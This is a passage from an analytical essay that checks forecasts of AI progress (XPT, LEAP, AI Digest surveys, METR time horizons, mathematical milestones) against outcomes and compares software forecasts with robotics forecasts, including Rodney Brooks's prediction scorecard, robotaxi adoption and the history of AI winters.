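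The XPT's AI experts were also not necessarily people who build AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who noticed nobody "with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the participants he met. He met only a fraction of them, but the organizers seem to have chosen experts for their publications on risk. Machine learning researchers might have done better or worse. In an earlier exercise, several groups forecast the MATH and MMLU scores that AI would reach by June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* checks those forecasts, and its author came away somewhat more optimistic that experts can forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives.

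The tournament also had a public comparison group. According to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, it consisted of college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered some of the same questions. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between an average performer and one in the bottom 3%.

This is a large gap, but it covers every subject, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no separate figure for AI. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, so someone who gave an unlikely disaster a 20% chance lost accuracy. The same readiness to expect dramatic change would have helped on the AI questions. The result therefore shows that educated people without practice are much worse at estimating probabilities in general, but not that they were worse at forecasting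 AI.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because so many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so they might do less well on AI alone. Even so, expert advice is worth following only if it improves on extending the trend, which anyone can do.

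### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP's questions are newer than the XPT's, and most have years to run. Events have already tested four of them.

| LEAP question | Experts' median | Public's median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 | 14% | Not in the institute's summary | At least 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% | About 41% by the end of 2025 |
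| Chance of AI help with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | Similar | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. Because the question counts the best score so far, the final result can't be lower than 33%, even if later problem sets are harder.

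A reader commenting on the institute's results pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 beat it by only three. The forecast was too low, but a test this small gives only a rough measure of the error.

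The FrontierMath question has a stricter rule. It covers only the first three tiers of difficulty, relies on scores reported by the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, and allows for an adjustment if the problems have leaked into training data. Panelists saw a best score of 19%, from April 2025. By the end of that year, the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. It would have to rise another nine points in five years to match the public's median forecast, and 34 points to match the experts'.

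Murphy and colleagues also reported that 23% of experts expected AI to "saturate" FrontierMath by 2030, meaning to score at least 90%. This is the share of experts whose own median forecast was 90% or higher, not the probability a typical expert gave to saturation. After what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026, this minority's forecasts look more accurate than the median expert's.

### A mathematical problem solved early

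The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers forecasts from August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts under LEAP's question depends on how much AI contributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes an account in which Levent Alpoge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) leave out his part, but LEAP's question doesn't require AI to work alone. One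 panelist quoted its standard as a contribution "likely not producible without AI", which the proof appears to meet.

Other panelists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not shortened this wait. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) accepts that the proof has been "found and formally verified" but predicts that people will find it arduous to understand the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code. LEAP's question is about solving a problem rather than winning the prize, so panelists who allowed for the wait may have forecast the wrong event.

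A stricter question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), would still be open. It requires an AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result after peer review. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof would not count because Alpoge guided the AI, so the Metaculus forecast could still be accurate even though LEAP's was far too cautious.

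Murphy and colleagues score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.81, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If the event in the 2030 version of the question happens, the median expert's 20% would score 0.64, and the most optimistic quarter of experts, who gave at least 50%, would score 0.25 or better.

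Many of the panelists who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Skeptics tended to ignore or dismiss such statements from companies. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after the DeepMind statement. In this case, the head of DeepMind was a better guide than the institute's president, who had no stake in the answer, even though DeepMind's head obviously did.

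### An uncertain yardstick for software

METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published in May 2026, already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes higher, with almost eight months left in the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described continued fast progress in November, so the experts' median was very probably too low as well.

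The measurements are rough, partly because some of the human completion times behind them are only estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change a model's result by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 3.1-hour result could then be anything from 1.3 to 7.1 hours, a range much larger than the half-hour difference between the forecasts of the public and the superforecasters.

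The rate of doubling is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than getting from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A forecaster who extends the line on the chart therefore assumes that the harder steps will keep taking no longer than the easier ones.

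### Why early results make forecasts look slow

Checking LEAP's questions before their deadlines favors the conclusion that the experts' forecasts were too slow. A question about whether AI will solve a problem by 2040 can be answered "yes" at any time, but "no" only in 2040. Similarly, a record score can pass a forecast early, but nobody can tell that it has fallen short until the deadline. If half of the experts' long-term forecasts were too slow and half too fast, the slow ones would be identified first.

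The Olympiad question in the XPT has the same weakness, because participants forecast the year of the first gold medal. The other three XPT results aren't affected. Excluding the Olympiad question raises the experts' average probability from 24.6% to 30% and the superforecasters' from 9.7% to 12%, so both groups still thought the results unlikely.

The dates forecast for some milestones in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers have also passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace's team, reported that researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages (judged against a fluent but untrained translator) by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Large language models could arguably do both by 2023, so the forecasts were about one year too late for translation and three years too late for essays. These errors are small for forecasts made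 seven or eight years in advance. They are also much smaller than the effect of question wording on the same researchers' forecasts for human-level machines, which shifted by decades.

### A survey that got the benchmarks right

The forecasters in the AI Digest's survey for 2025 did much better. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its AI newsletter and the social network X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI reports that half expected HLMI by 2030, defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

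| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
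| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, so the forecasts did not consistently underestimate progress. The survey also had a fixed end date, so it avoids the bias in LEAP's early results.

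Part of the success came from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 people, 275 of whom answered after the announcement. For them, a forecast of 40% on FrontierMath meant predicting a rise of 16 points instead of 38.

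The revenue forecast was the worst miss in dollar terms. Respondents expected faster progress in AI than almost anyone else, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. The companies' revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

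The experts made the opposite mistake about public opinion and overestimated concern about technology. Their forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem was more than three times the actual share. Some had expected job losses and safety concerns to draw much more attention. Knowing a technology well may be little help in predicting how much other people will think about it.

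Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but a model could also meet the standard for a high rating by meaningfully helping a beginner create a known one.

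A forecaster who does well one year may not do well the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on 24-hour software tasks, while the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best measured result then jumped from about 5 hours to about 12 within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. She may have been right to change her mind, but the new measurement couldn't prove it on its own, because the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

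### Was the public further off?

The AI Digest survey had no public sample, so the evidence comparing experts with the public comes mostly from LEAP. AI has been progressing faster than either group expected on FrontierMath and the length of software tasks, and the public was further off because its median forecasts were lower than the experts'. On the Millennium Prize Problems, the two groups made nearly the same mistake.

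More questions will probably follow the pattern of the first two, because the public expected slower progress than the experts on most of them. But this favors the experts only if AI progress keeps exceeding their forecasts. If progress slows, the public's lower forecasts could prove more accurate, as the superforecasters' did for hydrogen.

Being good at forecasting other subjects doesn't seem to keep people from underestimating AI. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public with better forecasting records tended to expect slower progress on the Millennium Prize question, although the relationship was weak. The superforecasters in the XPT also had excellent records, and they gave the lowest probabilities to what AI achieved. Assuming that dramatic events are rare works well in geopolitics, but it led to underestimates in a field changing this fast.

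The public has expected progress on narrow questions to come later than it did, but it may have expected human-level AI too early. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American adult expected AGI within two years. Those two years had passed by the spring of 2026, when LEAP's experts, using a detailed definition, still put AGI around 2050. The 2023 respondents had no such definition, so nobody can score their answers properly, but if they meant roughly what the experts meant, their forecast was far too early.

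### From next year's scores to distant dates

When experts have been wrong about AI progress in software and mathematics, they have mostly predicted it would be slower than it was. This is some reason to think their 50% dates for human-level AI are too late, but how much too late depends on what they expect to take so long. Suppose an expert's 50% date is 2058 because they expect the kind of progress that benchmarks measure to take all of the remaining 32 years. If that progress is twice as fast as they assumed, the date moves to 2042. If they instead expect most of the delay to come from problems that benchmarks leave out, the same speedup might move the date by only a year or two.

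The AI Futures Project's forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but those who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well as those who expected it sooner. The scores therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's timelines to the other's. The project noted that it would be naive to conclude from the benchmark results that the world was on track for the forecasters' median HLMI date of 2030. It describes HLMI as covering every cognitive task, an easier standard than Epoch AI's.

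AI models can also score high on a benchmark while progress in real work is slow. RE-Bench consists of seven self-contained problems with quick feedback, while researchers at an AI company work on many things at once in a codebase of millions of lines. Epoch AI cautions that a model could do well on the benchmark without being able to automate that research.

The XPT provides a more direct test of whether short-term accuracy is related to views about the distant future, though for risks rather than timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

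The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

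## Are forecasts about robots different from forecasts about software?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most groups have underestimated AI's recent progress in software and mathematics. Forecasts about robots have more often been too optimistic. In 2017, the year of Walsh's survey, executives of major companies were predicting self-driving cars within a few years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions, and by his count none of the 18 whose dates have passed came true.

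Walsh urged caution partly because machines had trouble handling objects. His advice might therefore suit robots even if it did not suit software.

### Scarce data, costly bodies and safety rules

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. Nobody has a comparable store of data on how hard fingers press on a wet glass or a shirt collar, so companies that build robots must collect much of it themselves. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), how fast the field advances will depend on the supply of high-quality training data and on how well engineers combine it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

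Brooks doubts that the current data will be enough. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, first at MIT and then at Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of them to factories. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. People can grasp objects they cannot see and move several small ones around in one hand, and he had not seen a video from any company of a robot doing either. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

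A humanoid body makes even simple jobs harder. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin gave the example of picking up a block and putting it somewhere else. A robot on a stable, wheeled base can plan this using positions alone, but one on legs must also plan forces, velocities and accelerations to stay upright.

The hardware has limits of its own. GESDA's *Robotic hardware* explains that the computers and moving parts use so much power that mobile robots cannot run for long. Robots are also expensive, although prices are falling. A company can copy software almost for free, but it has to build every robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly factories and component suppliers could respond if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work. Even then, the time needed to build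 the robots would delay their effect on jobs.

Safety standards require industrial robots to have a red button that cuts power to the motors. If someone presses it on a robot balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on a person nearby. Rethink Robotics had a similar problem with heavy robot arms and solved it with a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet invented a solution for balancing robots. Many manufacturers have turned to lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall. But these cannot carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, and elder care is one of the main uses companies propose for humanoids.

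### From demonstration to deployment

A demonstration shows that a machine can do something at least once, in conditions its builders chose. To deploy the machine, a company has to make it work every day for paying customers, in conditions the company doesn't control.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that many bad predictions come from confusing forecasts about robots with forecasts about software. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Wide deployment then takes another 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. A technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy, while hype can spread within months. His estimate for software looks too long for AI, given how quickly ChatGPT gained users, but self-driving cars fit his estimate for hardware well. Brooks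 attended a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. He first rode in a predecessor of the cars run by Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, in 2012. In 2026, Waymo still had a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

A power cut in that city on December 20, 2025, exposed one of the problems that appear only at scale. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that this is safe. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections.

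Waymo also pays gig workers for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A human taxi driver does this without anyone noticing, so a demonstration of automated driving can easily leave it out.

### Learned walking and cheaper machines

Some parts of robotics have advanced quickly. Biswas told AIhub that humanoids at RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, had improved sharply over the previous couple of years. They fell less often and no longer needed people to follow them around. He credited several changes, including better hardware and learned control. Engineers used to write the rules for walking by hand, but most modern humanoids use control that is learned in simulation and then transferred to the physical robot.

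The 2026 RoboCup competition had 55 humanoid teams and a demonstration game with 11 robots on each side. RoboCup's trustees play against the robots every year and used to win easily. Biswas said winning still wasn't hard for them, but was "getting less easy". From 2028, only humanoids will play soccer at RoboCup.

Simulation eases the shortage of data because a simulated robot can practice walking without breaking anything. But soccer tests walking, balance and vision far more than hands. Biswas said that humanoids are rarely the right solution for a practical job today. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol expected some of the new technology to transfer to other robots, and preferred machines built for particular tasks.

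Low prices are another reason for optimism. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 by then. Its 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%, and one reason they cite is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than that. A robot could meet these conditions without being quick or reliable enough for most buyers.

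Speakers at the annual Davos meeting in January 2026 were even more optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reports that they considered the core technical groundwork largely complete. But even they expected domestic robots to need further advances.

Investors have not waited for these advances. The State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find useful products, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* concedes the error but maintains that its doubts about deployment may still prove right. The rise in funding is evidence of what investors expect, but it doesn't show how capable the robots are.

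### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. In others, he predicted that it would happen by a given year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

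| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo has offered something similar since 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
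| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Still open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was a little too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought he was very pessimistic.

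However, a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2021" is correct if the event happens in 2022, in 2090 or never, so the earlier the date, the lower the risk of being wrong. Brooks's prediction about electric cars counts as correct, although their share of sales is less than a third of what he thought possible by 2027. His record is stronger evidence that the rapid timelines of 2018 were wrong than that he knew when things would happen.

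Brooks also scores himself, which matters most when events are ambiguous. He had predicted that driverless taxis with free choice of destination would arrive no earlier than 2032, and he acknowledges that by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He puts the prediction in a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than marking it as a plain miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars do not always stop where a passenger wants. An independent judge might well call the prediction eight years too pessimistic. Brooks was stricter with himself in another case, where he decided that taxis with remote help would count toward his 50 cities, and that prediction still looked safe.

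In mid-2026, Brooks scored seven of his predictions before their dates of 2026 to 2028, because he saw no realistic way for them to fail. A late surprise could still prove him wrong, so his early scoring has the opposite bias from early scoring of LEAP, which favors events that have already happened.

He admits to several misses. He predicted that the next big idea in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that idea, but he did not foresee what it would be. He expected governments to fund basic research on robots for elderly care, and they did not. His most relevant miss for hardware was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year. So complex machines can sometimes spread quickly, although SpaceX was its own customer for about half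 of the launches.

In March 2025, Brooks posted five predictions for the ten years to 2036, which he added to his scorecard in January 2026. Two concern robots. One is that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, with profits depending on how often humans must intervene. The other is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will remain unsafe near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. The dexterity prediction will be hard to score, because Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

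The other three are about quantum computers, successors to today's neural networks, and ways to control language models. All five describe the direction of change without giving a date.

### Robotaxis in LEAP

LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in autonomous vehicles. The question counts vehicles at Level 4 or above on the scale of the engineering association SAE, which drive themselves within set areas or conditions without a person having to take over. Panelists saw an estimate that 0.27% of trips were autonomous in the last quarter of 2024, all of them with Waymo. Murphy and colleagues give the medians for 2030. The growth rates below assume six years of steady growth from 0.27%.

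| Group | Median share of trips in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 2.0 times |
| Public | 12% | 1.9 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 1.8 times |

The three groups therefore expected similar growth rates, but small differences in those rates add up over six years. All three expected the share to grow about thirtyfold or more, so none of them forecast slow progress.

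The experts were bolder about the near future. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives their median forecast for 2027 as 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year from late 2024. To reach 20% in 2030, it would then have to grow by only about 40% a year.

The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, is also a coauthor of the LEAP report. He assumed that the share would double every year, which gave him 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, so a single year without growth in between would halve the 2030 figure. He compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because each new city has its own regulations and physical obstacles. He said he could be wrong if loose regulation let Tesla convert many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or if an accident provoked a backlash.

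The evidence since then is mixed. In May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 vehicles and was building 2,000 more, and it planned to double its number of cities in 2026. Both increases are closer to doubling than to tripling. But by mid-2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, roughly five times the number one tally had found there a year earlier. That permission is only an upper limit, and trips do not necessarily grow at the same rate as vehicles or cities.

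Tesla has not caused the sudden jump that Mayland considered. In October 2025, its chief executive announced that it would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he changed this target to doubling the fleet, which had started at 30. At the end of the year, each car serving paying customers still had a safety monitor.

A ride that LEAP counts as driverless may not count for Brooks. He thinks Waymo falls somewhat short of Level 4 because its cars rely on help from remote workers. The companies do not publish how often these workers help, but Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles.

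LEAP devoted one of its later waves to robotics, so forecasts about more kinds of robots can eventually be scored. Its scenarios for 2030 also include robots. In the moderate scenario Karger and colleagues describe, AI can complete five-day coding tasks and robots can navigate homes and perform basic tasks. In the rapid scenario, robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Economists gave a 61% chance that one of these two would be the best match, AI experts 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. These forecasts don't separate expectations about robots from expectations about software. For example, no scenario fits a person who expects AI to complete five-day coding tasks but expects no useful household robots.

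### Trucks by 2027

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027. That date is close, and whether they were right depends on what counts as driving a truck.

As in their other forecasts, the standard was what unaided machines could do, not what companies had adopted. A company could run driverless trucks on one carefully mapped highway without meeting it, and engineers could meet it before any freight company had bought a driverless truck.

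Robotaxis provide some indirect evidence. According to Brooks, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Long-distance trucks do most of their driving on freeways. If the company with the most experience has left freeways and still needs remote workers on city streets, 2027 looks too early for unaided trucks. A standard that allowed remote help would be easier to meet. The researchers gave even odds of success by 2027, so missing that date by a few years would not be a serious error.

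### Humanoids in factories and homes

Robots with a partly human shape have done useful factory work for years. Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms and an upper body but no legs, between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years nonstop, when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

Walking humanoids have achieved much less so far. Figure, which investors have valued at $39 billion, says it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024 (The Robot Report, 2026). We cannot tell from this how many robots are at work or how much they do without help.

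At the start of 2026, Brooks judged that walking humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. By his account, companies released videos of robots handling objects on their own, but a person controlled the robot remotely in every live demonstration. The plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. The machines ran for only minutes, could not recharge themselves, and needed human help to get up after a fall. His assessment is harsh, and his current company, Robust AI, sells a different kind of mobile robot, but several people who make humanoids were also cautious. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

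Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different. One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so a robot can succeed there if its task is narrow enough. He thinks the homes in videos of humanoid robots are film sets, with wide walkways and no people around. He predicted that a robot able to navigate almost any American home would be on sale no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now thinks both dates are probably too optimistic, because nobody has shown such a robot even in a laboratory.

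Forecasts for household robots vary widely. The chief executive of one humanoid robot company predicted that they would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, said in August 2026 that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development was slow (International Business Times, *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade*, 2026). His caution is more credible because he has an interest in selling robots sooner. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a similar forecast from Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expected a humanoid that could do household chores to take about another decade.

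The same forum discussion cites a panel of experts who expected in 2020 and 2021 that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years. That forecast has four or five years left. It concerns what a machine could do, so most people may still be washing dishes by hand in 2031 even if it is right.

### Whose expectations are too high?

The record on robots supports lower expectations than those of the executives who promised self-driving cars by 2020 or humanoids in a tenth of homes by 2030, but that doesn't mean the public should lower its own. In LEAP, the public expected a smaller share of rides to be autonomous in 2030 than the experts did. In Pew's survey, US adults were much less likely than AI experts to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. On both questions, the public would have to expect more from robots to match the experts.

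Walsh's advice fits robotics better than software, but mainly as a warning about the delay between a demonstration and wide use. Someone who sees a video of a robot folding a shirt should not expect to own one soon. Robots are still improving, though. Learned control has improved walking within a few years, and robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several cities.

The case that roboticists are better guides is weaker than Brooks's record suggests. He was right to reject the timelines of 2017, and his reasons came from long experience of making robots work for customers. But he is one person who chose to publish predictions, and others in his field were building the companies whose promises failed. The roboticists Walsh surveyed gave almost the same dates for human-level machines as his AI experts, and he did not ask them when any particular robot would be in use. Mayland, who is not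 a roboticist, reached a cautious forecast for 2027 by extending the growth rate and considering regulation. Experience of deploying robots may be more useful for predicting how soon they will be common than knowledge of how they work.

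## When is a change of expectations after a breakthrough an overreaction?

Walsh's advice reflects an old worry among AI researchers that when a machine does something striking, people will take it as a sign of general ability and hope for more than the technology can deliver. They fear that funding and trust will collapse when disappointment follows. But people who give this warning seldom specify how much a breakthrough should change expectations, and without that standard nobody can tell an overreaction from a sensible response.

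### One task and general ability

Seven months after Walsh's survey closed, Brooks (2017) complained in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* of "hysteria" about how powerful AI and robots would become and how quickly. MIT Technology Review published an adapted version a month later as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One of his main arguments is that people judge machines the way they judge one another. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. An image-labeling program in 2017 could write the caption but couldn't answer either question.

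Brooks called the caption a performance and the wider knowledge a competence. A person's performance is good evidence of their competence, so observers expect the same of machines. Brooks later made this inference the first of three laws about AI, adding that observers usually wildly overestimate a system's competence.

Brooks also warned against assuming that trends will continue. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage in an iPod costing up to $400 grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Yearly doubling after that would have produced a 160,000-gigabyte iPod by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes. Growth had stopped once a device could hold anyone's music, photos and videos. Brooks thought people were making the same mistake about deep learning, whose success he called "an isolated event" that had taken 30 years to prepare. More such events might come, but no law determined how often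 they would.

Brooks's essay begins with Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future. It holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978, came close to canceling the program several times in the 1980s, and first used it in combat in 1991. GPS now helps synchronize electrical grids and tracks fleets of trucks.

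Amara's law is hard to use as a forecasting rule because, as Brooks himself points out, it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. People can cite it whether they think 2040 is too early or too late for human-level AI. The law also has exceptions, such as the Hyperloop, a proposed system of high-speed travel through tubes. Brooks notes that the companies building it have all shut down, so people did not underestimate its long-run effect.

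### Who raised the hopes before the AI winters?

The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when expert systems were attracting heavy investment. These programs applied rules that engineers got from interviewing human specialists. At a conference that year, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which military self-driving vehicles failed, start-ups closed and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts how much of this came true by the end of the decade. The table also includes earlier cuts that many accounts treat as a first winter.

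| Episode | What researchers promised | What funders cut | Reasons for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Automatic translation of Russian documents | American research funding | An official panel judged human translators cheaper, faster and more accurate |
| British AI, 1973 | A general science of machine intelligence | Support at most universities | A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill |
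| American defense grants, 1970s | Machines able to do any job in an organization by 1985 | Research without a direct military use | A law meant to limit military influence on universities |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | Military uses of AI, including self-driving vehicles | The vehicle project, then much of the AI work | Disappointing results, budget cuts and new priorities |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Software to replace scarce human experts | Corporate spending | High maintenance costs and a shortage of skilled staff |

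Walsh blamed the winters on public expectations that outran progress, citing a 2008 article by the computer scientist James Hendler. But according to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), Hendler gave three other causes for the 1980s winter: American funding cuts in the 1970s, researchers' tendency to disown expert systems that were succeeding in industry, and cheap hardware that upset the balance of power within research. Hendler did quote Lighthill's complaint that AI had not had the impact that was "then promised", but the promises had come from researchers. One of them, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years".

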